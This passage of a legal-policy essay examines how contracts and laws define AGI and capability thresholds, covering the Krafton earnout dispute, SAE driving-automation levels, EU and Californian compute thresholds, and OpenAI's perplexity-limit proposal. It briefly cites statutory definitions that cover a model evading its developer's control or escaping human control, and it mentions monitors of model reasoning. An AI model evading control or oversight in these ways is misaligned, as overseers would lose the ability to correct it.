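The Krafton case has stronger evidence of motive. Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million plus an earnout of up to $250 million. In May 2025, Krafton's staff projected that the studio's next game would trigger an earnout payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive feared looking like a "pushover" and asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. Krafton then locked the studio out of the platform it needed to release the game, and dismissed the studio's chief executive and both founders.

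Krafton said at first that the studio had planned to release the game too early. Judge Will had internal messages in which executives discussed the earnout and a takeover, so she did not have to infer Krafton's motive from dates. She held that Krafton had broken its promise to leave the studio's leaders in control. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the earnout period by 258 days, and left damages for later.

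Judge Will restored the lost time instead of treating the revenue target as met. If a licensee had obstructed testing for 258 days before a contractual deadline, a court might likewise extend the deadline, but it would not necessarily find that the system was AGI. The parties could agree in advance on a stronger consequence for obstruction, such as shifting the burden of proof to the party responsible.

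### Reducing the stakes

Good faith becomes relevant only after someone has behaved badly, but a drafter can reduce the temptation to do so from the start. The table applies three remedies to the invented example, with the vague definition and the same dispute costs.

| Design | Developer declares if its chance exceeds | Licensee contests unless that chance exceeds | Width of the disputed range of scores |
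|---|---|---|---|
| One consequence worth $10 billion | 9% | 95% | 30 points |
| Five steps worth $2 billion each | 33% | 75% | 11 points at each step |
| One $10 billion consequence, but the developer pays the licensee $8 billion on leaving | 33% | 75% | 11 points |
| One $10 billion consequence, and the loser of a dispute pays the winner $3 billion | 24% | 78% | 15 points |

Smaller steps make each dispute less tempting, but the five disputed ranges add up to 55 points, more than the original 30. Steps therefore work best if the parties also agree on a cheap way to settle small disputes. The steps also need to be independent of one another. J&J's ten milestones did not prevent a dispute over more than $1 billion, because the same conduct caused J&J to miss several of them.

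A gradual payment can also create a strong incentive if it rises too steeply. Once Unknown Worlds' revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton owed $3.12 for each additional dollar until the payment reached its $250 million limit, at revenue of about $150 million. Within that range, each extra dollar of sales cost Krafton more than it brought in.

An exit payment compensates the licensee and gives the developer a cost as well as a benefit when AGI arrives. It narrows the disputed range as much as the five steps do, but requires only one finding. But the parties have to estimate the licence's value years in advance. If the licence turned out to be worth $50 billion, an $8 billion payment would leave $42 billion at stake. An independent valuation at the time of the finding would reduce this risk.

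Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI already had something to lose as well as gain from a declaration of AGI. The declaration would have saved it money on revenue payments, but it would also have lifted the computing limits on Microsoft's attempts to build AGI with OpenAI's technology, making Microsoft a stronger competitor.

Making the loser pay discourages both weak declarations and weak challenges. It can also deter a smaller company from bringing a good case if losing would bankrupt it.

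Disclosure helps a certifier decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, though it does not change what each party stands to gain. Panel members should disclose their investments and consulting work, and benchmark makers should disclose who funded them. The developer should list every relevant test it ran, including those it did not publish, and any position on AGI it has taken before a regulator. Aguilera Briones, for example, acknowledges that the paper's policy conclusions could benefit its author professionally, and adds that disclosing an interest lets others inspect it but does not neutralise it.

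## A precedent: driving-automation levels in law

Google DeepMind's researchers modelled their scale on the levels of driving automation, which American lawmakers had already begun to write into binding rules. The levels come from J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first published in January 2014. California and Texas use them to decide which vehicles need state permission, and a federal agency uses them to decide which crashes companies must report. Britain considered the levels but wrote its own legal test.

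### What separates the levels

J3016 sorts driving features by how a person and a system divide the driving. The table follows the April 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over if the system cannot continue | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
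| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, which does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to respond | Limited conditions |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
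| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

A feature's operational design domain is the limited set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight at low speed. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most to lawyers. Within the domain, a Level 2 driver must supervise constantly, even while the car steers and brakes. A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 user doesn't have to respond to an alert, because the car will bring itself to a safe stop.

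A higher level does not mean better technology. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs a much more capable system. The level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so one car might have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature.

J3016 is more like DeepMind's autonomy scale, which runs from tool to agent, than its performance scale, because J3016 and the autonomy scale both describe how tasks are divided between human and machine. J3016 has no equivalent of "at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults", so its success in law is only weak evidence that a performance percentile would work in law.

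### Who assigns a level?

SAE International describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". It also lists answering questions of scope in laws and regulations as an intended use. These statements are compatible because a legislature can use the levels to identify the vehicles a law covers, but it has to write the duties itself.

A bigger difficulty for lawyers is that manufacturers assign the levels and nobody measures them. SAE International considers it impossible in practice to specify tests that would conclusively verify a feature's level. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so a feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 on a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype remains at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

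The manufacturer still cannot pick any level it likes. For example, a feature that sometimes depends on a remote person to take over is Level 3, and the manufacturer would be wrong to call it Level 4. An outsider with access to the design documents and the owner's manual could find that mistake without a road test.

Design intent would be a poor trigger for AGI. OpenAI has intended to build AGI since at least 2018, so someone could argue that its early prototypes already counted as AGI.

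### Which duties depend on the level?

The California Legislature defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology meets the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The manufacturer must test the vehicle with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy it. Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). None of these requirements apply to manufacturers of Level 2 features.

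Texas sets its threshold one level higher. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorization to operate Level 4 or 5 vehicles commercially, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Texas, United States* describes Level 3 as fully allowed, with further requirements only at Levels 4 and 5. A Level 3 car would therefore count as an autonomous vehicle in California but would not need this authorization in Texas.

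The federal rules come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives each level the same meaning as in the April 2021 edition of J3016. The order requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads if the vehicle's driving-automation system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
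|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an inflated air bag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Report by the middle of the following month |

A company that fails to report a crash can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Level 2 and Level 3 systems carry the same reporting duties for the most serious crashes, so a company gains less by classifying a Level 3 system as Level 2 than it would if Level 2 carried no duties.

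None of these duties depends on the distinction between Levels 4 and 5. That distinction is the most like an AGI threshold, since it separates a system that works in a limited domain from one that works wherever people can. SAE International admits that the literal Level 5 standard might be impossible to meet, and allows exceptions for legal and business limits. Texas, California and NHTSA avoid the problem by treating the two levels alike.

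### What happens when SAE revises the standard?

These laws use incorporation by reference, adopting an outside text by naming it instead of copying it. Lawmakers must then decide whether to adopt one dated edition or whichever edition is current at any given time.

Citing a dated edition of a standard keeps the law stable, but the law can become outdated when the standard is revised. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) still incorporated SAE's September 2016 edition, although SAE had issued a new one in June 2018. California's legislature updated the statutory definition to the April 2021 edition later in 2021, and the DMV announced matching changes to its rules in *Update Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2022).

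An open-ended reference avoids this delay but lets a private committee change the law's reach. In earlier editions of J3016, for example, the category of vehicles designed for driverless operation on all their trips included only Level 4 and 5 vehicles. In the 2021 edition, it also includes some Level 3 vehicles, if a remote person is ready to take over. If a state had exempted this category from the rules on steering wheels and pedals and tied the exemption to the latest edition, SAE's committee would have widened the exemption without a vote by any legislator.

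California has used both methods. Its statute refers to the April 2021 edition "as may be revised". The DMV's January 2026 draft of its new testing rules contained the same words, but the final version, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, omits them from the definition. If SAE moves the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, a manufacturer could argue that the new edition applies under the statute and the old one under the rules. A court would then have to decide whether "as may be revised" covers later editions, and whether the legislature could give a private body that much influence over who needs a permit.

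The danger is greater in a contract if one party employs the people who write the scale. If Google licensed technology until a system reached a level on "DeepMind's scale, as revised", Google's own staff could change the threshold.

### Why did Britain write its own test?

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission advised the British government on automated vehicles in a joint report of January 2022. They used much of SAE's vocabulary but did not tie their legal test to any of its levels.

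One reason was that SAE's levels depend on the designer's intention, whereas the Commissions wanted a regulator to verify what a vehicle could do. They had also found that people disagreed about what each level covered, even within the field, so a statute that referred to "Level 3" would have caused the same confusion.

The Law Commissions were mainly concerned with responsibility. Driver assistance improves gradually, and a very good Level 2 feature can look much like a car that drives itself. But a person who has been told to stop watching the road cannot fairly be blamed for missing a hazard, so the law needs a definite point at which responsibility passes from the driver. The Law Commissions called everything beyond that point "self-driving", partly because SAE does not use the term, which left them free to give it a precise legal meaning.

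Under the Commissions' test, a vehicle must drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. It may ask the person in the driving seat to take over, but only with a clear signal and enough time to respond. Some Level 3 features could pass this test and others would fail. SAE expects a Level 3 user to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, without any request from the system, but the Commissions would not let a self-driving vehicle rely on the user to notice.

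The company behind the vehicle would have to submit evidence that the vehicle is safe, and a public authority would decide whether to authorise it. While an authorised feature was driving, the person in the driver's seat could not be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. The company would face regulatory sanctions instead.

Parliament largely followed this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which names no SAE level. The Act's test requires both that the manufacturer intended a feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously and that the vehicle can do so safely and legally. The government must also set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

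Competent and careful drivers are a more useful comparison population for a court than the "humans" in OpenAI's charter. British judges already compare a motorist with a competent and careful driver when they decide whether someone drove carelessly, so they have many earlier cases to draw on. They have no such cases for a competent and careful worker across the whole economy.

Writing a separate test still left some questions open. The Commissions treated the required degree of safety as a political judgement. They also declined to say how many seconds a person needs to take back control, because the research was unsettled. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems sets a minimum of ten seconds, but some of the people they consulted doubted that this was nearly long enough to take over a moving car safely. The British approach leaves such questions to public authorities that can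 demand evidence and update their answers.

### Tesla's Level 2 features

In the United States, a federal policy of September 2016 made manufacturers responsible for determining a feature's level in line with SAE's definitions, and NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features were at Level 2, so they fell outside California's permit system for autonomous vehicles and under the lighter of the two sets of federal reporting duties. But from May 2021, Tesla's website described the system as designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

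Since a J3016 level depends on design intent, that sentence reads like a description of Level 4 or 5. California could have argued that Tesla was making autonomous vehicles without the necessary permits. The DMV instead accused Tesla of false advertising, saying the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. The accusation was consistent with the Level 2 classification, because drivers had to supervise the cars.

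Administrative law judge Juliet Cox agreed that the marketing was misleading, finding that Tesla had "misrepresented the level of automation currently available", according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads*. She proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted her findings in December 2025 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently. It also gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

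Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it ended Autopilot in the United States, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The DMV confirmed in February that Tesla would avoid suspension. Tesla still asked a Los Angeles court to set the decision aside, calling it "deeply flawed", according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026). In a separate case that October, a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla's California customers to bring class action claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

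The DMV's case changed how Tesla described its system but not the system's level. For more than four years, Tesla had the lighter duties of Level 2 while its advertising suggested a higher level. There was no finding that Tesla had chosen the wrong level to escape regulation.

California's 2026 rules would make that combination harder to maintain. They cover any vehicle capable of operating at Levels 3 to 5 or "designed with the goal" of doing so. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media sources. It could therefore use a manufacturer's claims about its design as evidence. The manufacturer could answer that the feature it sells today is designed to be supervised, and that driverless operation is a goal for a later product. The rules contain no method for distinguishing a finished Level 2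 product from an early version of a Level 4 one.

NHTSA reports that companies have filed crashes of Level 2 systems as crashes of automated driving systems, and vice versa. The first mistake exposes a company to heavier duties, so some of these errors probably came from honest confusion, even though the order defines every level.

### How much of this applies to AGI?

Driving is a bounded task, so J3016 can list its parts, such as steering, braking and responding to objects on the road, and leave out decisions about where to go. Each feature below Level 5 also has a named domain, so a manufacturer can claim that a car drives itself on certain motorways without claiming anything about city streets. AGI has no agreed list of tasks, and a system limited to a named domain would hardly count as general.

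Regulators also learn from crash reports, which can show that a rule covers too little or requires too much, although they do not establish a feature's level. NHTSA has issued four versions of its crash-reporting order since June 2021. The parties to an AGI clause have no comparable series of results to learn from.

These differences make the driving levels a poor argument for using an AGI scale unchanged. They also strengthen the British objections, since lawyers found a descriptive scale inadequate even for a task that engineers could define and regulators could observe. The Commissions started from the legal consequence, the transfer of blame from a person to a company, and looked for the fact that justified it. The parties to an AI licence could do the same. If they want the licence to end when the developer no longer needs the licensee's money, or when customers can replace whole teams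 of staff, a test of that fact may serve them better than any level.

California's experience supports letting someone other than the developer look beyond the developer's label and reject its classification. The developer's public claims should count as evidence but not decide the matter. Tesla's advertising described capabilities its cars did not have, and a regulator that took it literally would have issued driverless permits for cars that still needed drivers.

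The operational design domain may be the most useful idea to borrow. A contract could specify bookkeeping, translation and customer support, in English, with a fixed list of software, and testers could check whether a system did that work without supervision. This would give the parties a threshold they could apply, but it would probably be too narrow to call AGI.

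## Setting thresholds in AI law

Legislators have mostly set thresholds for the most capable AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. None of the main laws in the table uses a scale of capability levels.

| Law | Models above the line | What else matters | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25 operations | The company can argue that its model should be exempt, and the European Commission can add models below the line | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
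| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The same revenue condition | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

South Korea also uses 10^26 operations in the rules under its AI Basic Act.

### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act's lower tier covers "general-purpose" models, which it defines as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). This resembles the generality half of Google DeepMind's scale, but it sets no percentile, comparison population or minimum number of tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore add a rough numerical test. A model normally counts if its training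 took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not count, however much compute its training used.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition cannot become obsolete, because it changes as the best models improve. But a company cannot apply it without knowing what its rivals' models can do. On a strict reading, a model could leave the tier when a rival releases a better one. The same wording would not work as an AGI trigger, because some model is always the most advanced, so the clause would apply on the day the parties signed.

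The Act makes the definition workable by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

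The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without further training and how well it learns new ones
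- its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model

A capability scale would measure several of these, but the annex doesn't assign them weights or thresholds. A designated company can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The 10^25 threshold therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. A company whose model exceeds it has to show that the model does not belong in the upper tier, while the Commission has to show that a model below it does.

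### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model" with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers", and only they must also publish and follow a safety framework.

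The revenue condition spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue doesn't measure how capable a model is. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could train the most capable model in the world and still have only the lighter duties.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to match California's thresholds. The version first passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. This addressed a gap in compute thresholds, because a distilled model can inherit much of the large model's ability with far less compute of its own. The EU AI Act's recitals instead count the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the definition in California's SB 53 does not mention.

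### What does training compute measure?

A developer can estimate training compute for a standard language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to learn from it. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

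Meta could calculate that figure before training, without recruiting a human sample or choosing a harness, and a regulator could check it against hardware records and cloud bills. Two engineers whose estimates differ by 10% will still agree on which side of 10^26 the model falls. None of the tests of general capability described earlier is nearly as cheap or certain.

Training compute is an unreliable measure of capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model five months after Meta released Llama 3.1. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and about a third of the EU's threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's technical report, V3 outperforms that Llama model on most of the benchmarks listed. Under the AI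 Act, the Llama model would be in the upper tier automatically, while V3 would be included only if the Commission designated it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. If the same rate has held since, a developer in December 2026 would need about 23 times less compute, or roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, to match the performance that took 10^25 in 2023. Meanwhile, the threshold still covers new models that no longer stand out.

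Compute is also a poor guide to what a developer builds around a model. Osmond and Jego (2026) observe in *Mind the Gap* that an advanced model used only to write text has no agency, while a smaller, older one can be highly "agentic" if software lets it act repeatedly and change a database. This is a strong objection to using compute to regulate autonomous action, but a weaker one where the danger is information, because a model that explains how to make a nerve agent does harm by writing text.

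Legislators expected some of this drift. The Commission can itself change the 10^25 figure. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

How much the drift matters depends on what the threshold is used for. These laws use compute to decide which companies must carry out expensive tests or publish documents. Compute is a reasonable choice for that purpose, because catching a harmless model only creates some unnecessary work for the developer, and the EU at least has another way to regulate a dangerous model that the threshold misses. It would have been a poor choice for Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract, where one wrong answer about whether AGI had been reached could have ended a licence worth billions of dollars, with no fallback.

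### Laws and bills that name AGI or superintelligence

Lawmakers have used terms such as "AGI" mainly where no company's duties depend on them. For example, the US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including AGI. If the committee's members disagree about what AGI means, they can explain the disagreement in their report.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence by three conditions. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. AI that someone could easily modify to meet all three conditions would also qualify.

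A company's lawyers would have trouble advising on this.

| What the company would ask | What the definition provides |
|---|---|
| Which domains, and how do we count "most"? | No list and no weights |
| Whose performance do we have to match? | "Human", without saying typical or expert |
| How long must the system work alone? | No number of hours or days |
| How easy is "easily modified"? | No limit on money, time or skill |
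| What would show a potential to escape control? | No test, and a plausible possibility is enough |
| Can we find out before we train the model? | Only by forecasting its abilities |

The second part alone would arguably cover a system at DeepMind's Competent level, which is far below what most people call superintelligence. The third part makes the definition demanding. It is also the hardest to test, because letting a system try to escape control would be unsafe.

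The bill would require developers to submit "advanced" AI systems to a federal testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It initially identifies those systems by the 10^26-operation threshold, so companies' main duties do not depend on its definition of superintelligence. That definition mostly guides what the government should look for and report to Congress, so its vagueness does less harm.

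President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that federal agencies must say "super intelligence" instead, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

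If "super intelligence" replaces "AI" in federal usage, it will cover spam filters. Legal scholars use the term much more narrowly. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) applies it to AI agents that can generally outperform humans in both cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. A contract that uses "superintelligence" without defining it could now let one party argue that ordinary software qualifies. A court would probably reject that argument, but the other party would still have to pay lawyers to answer it.

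A law could instead rely on levels of autonomy. Osmond and Jego object that if regulators defined "agentic AI" as Level 4 or 5 systems, they would create a "safe harbour" for Level 3 systems, which already plan and carry out several steps with outside tools. On the scale they discuss, Level 3 systems lack persistence, so a developer might stay below Level 4 by wiping the system's memory between tasks. Every threshold leaves something unregulated below it, so this objection is only as strong as the evidence that Level 3 systems can do serious harm. Still, any law that borrows a scale risks encouraging developers to design products that sit just under the chosen level.

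### Thresholds for a named dangerous capability

A law can take a middle way between counting operations and defining general intelligence by naming one harmful thing that a model might help someone do. Because the harm is specific, nobody has to decide what share of all human work counts as "most".

SB 53 takes this approach in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading its developer's control. Another is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would "constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. Kolt quotes this wording from both SB 53 and RAISE. Courts have centuries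 of cases on theft, but those cases also depend on intent. The statutes avoid attributing intent to a model by classifying its conduct as if a person had committed it.

SB 53 leaves companies to specify in their safety frameworks how capable a model must be before it poses such a risk. The frameworks set thresholds like these for biology.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
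| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a person |
| Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2026 | Significantly helps people to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Does the same for novel weapons |

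These are two-step capability scales, and each step has a consequence. At OpenAI, for example, a model that reaches the lower threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher threshold also needs them during development.

OpenAI measures "meaningful help" against the tools of 2021, so the baseline stays fixed. If the baseline were the tools people have today, each new model would raise it, and a series of small improvements might never count as "meaningful help". AGI definitions leave this problem open.

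Testers can measure such help by giving the same task to people with and without the model. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic could not tell from this and other tests whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

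This reverses the burden of proof that would suit a licence, because under a safety rule a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger.

Although "meaningful" and "significantly" are still vague, and a written plan is only a proxy for making a weapon, a biologist, a security official and a judge would at least be arguing about the same thing.

### How binding are the companies' own thresholds?

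Before 2026, a safety framework was a promise, and a company that broke it risked bad publicity. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with one. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the law expressly allows several tiers. A company that does not follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

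SB 53 does not set a minimum for the thresholds. It holds a company to whatever version of its framework is in force, but the company can adopt a weaker one as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, TIME reported that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

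This may also discourage precise drafting. A company that promises to act "if the model provides significant uplift" can nearly always defend its conduct, whereas a breach would be plain if it had promised to act "if the model scores above 80% on this test." The incentive to be vague may be weak, since the $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

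The EU demands somewhat more from companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each of the main systemic risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and explain what safeguards each tier requires. These tiers are the closest thing to a capability scale now operating under a major AI law, but each company writes its own, so two companies could place equally dangerous models in different tiers.

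### Anthropic's finding on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic applied its biological thresholds when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers non-novel weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this finding but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

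Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests and made the finding, the same three roles that OpenAI had under its early terms with Microsoft. Unlike OpenAI, it had no counterparty who could sue. It also had a commercial reason to find that the model was below the threshold. An informed outsider agreed with the finding, which is some reassurance, but he was judging largely from what Anthropic had published.

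The finding is harder to verify in one respect than a finding of AGI would be, because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment of letting people try to build a new weapon with the model's help. Testers have to rely on safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. A model might do well on all the parts without being able to put them together, or fail an artificial version of a step that it could manage in practice.

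### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary with the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a company should have to demonstrate that sufficient safeguards are in place before it moves beyond "successive capability thresholds".

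They want to measure progress by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards prediction as the source of most of a model's intelligence, which developers' other methods then harness. Log-perplexity is the average surprise per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

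Here N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability is a score that developers agree not to go below.

Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would stop at a first limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

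Perplexity has the main advantages of compute, because it is a single number that a developer can calculate without recruiting people or building a harness. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements in training efficiency. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, who considers it "much better than just compute" for this reason.

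A limit on a model's average surprise per token would treat developers unequally because, as Davidmanheim points out, they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 700. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, it scores 0.70. If the second divides it into 1,400, it scores 0.50, a lower score that makes it appear far more capable. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would stop Anthropic first. The parties could avoid this problem by measuring surprise per character on the same text. They would also have to keep that text secret, as with any other test.

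A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the first phase of training. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close in OpenAI's published scores, although they came out almost three years apart. During those years OpenAI taught its models to reason through long problems, mostly in later phases of training. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

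Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this drift in 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and its perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokenization. At the same perplexity, scores rose about 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed perplexity limit (95% interval 35% to 75%). At those rates, a developer held at the limit would gain slightly more in two years than the best open models gain in one.

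Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, or to a world in which a limit pushes all research into the later phases. Such a shift in research would make the drift worse. A company might also deliberately raise its model's perplexity. Ivanov observes that a model that never predicts the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be highly capable. Regulators would notice this, but there may be subtler methods.

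The proposal is incomplete as law. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is arguably a better trigger than any capability score, because added capability becomes dangerous when people can no longer monitor the models. But monitoring also needs a test, and no one has proposed a passing score. Downes calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, though a published number and a named milestone would answer it.

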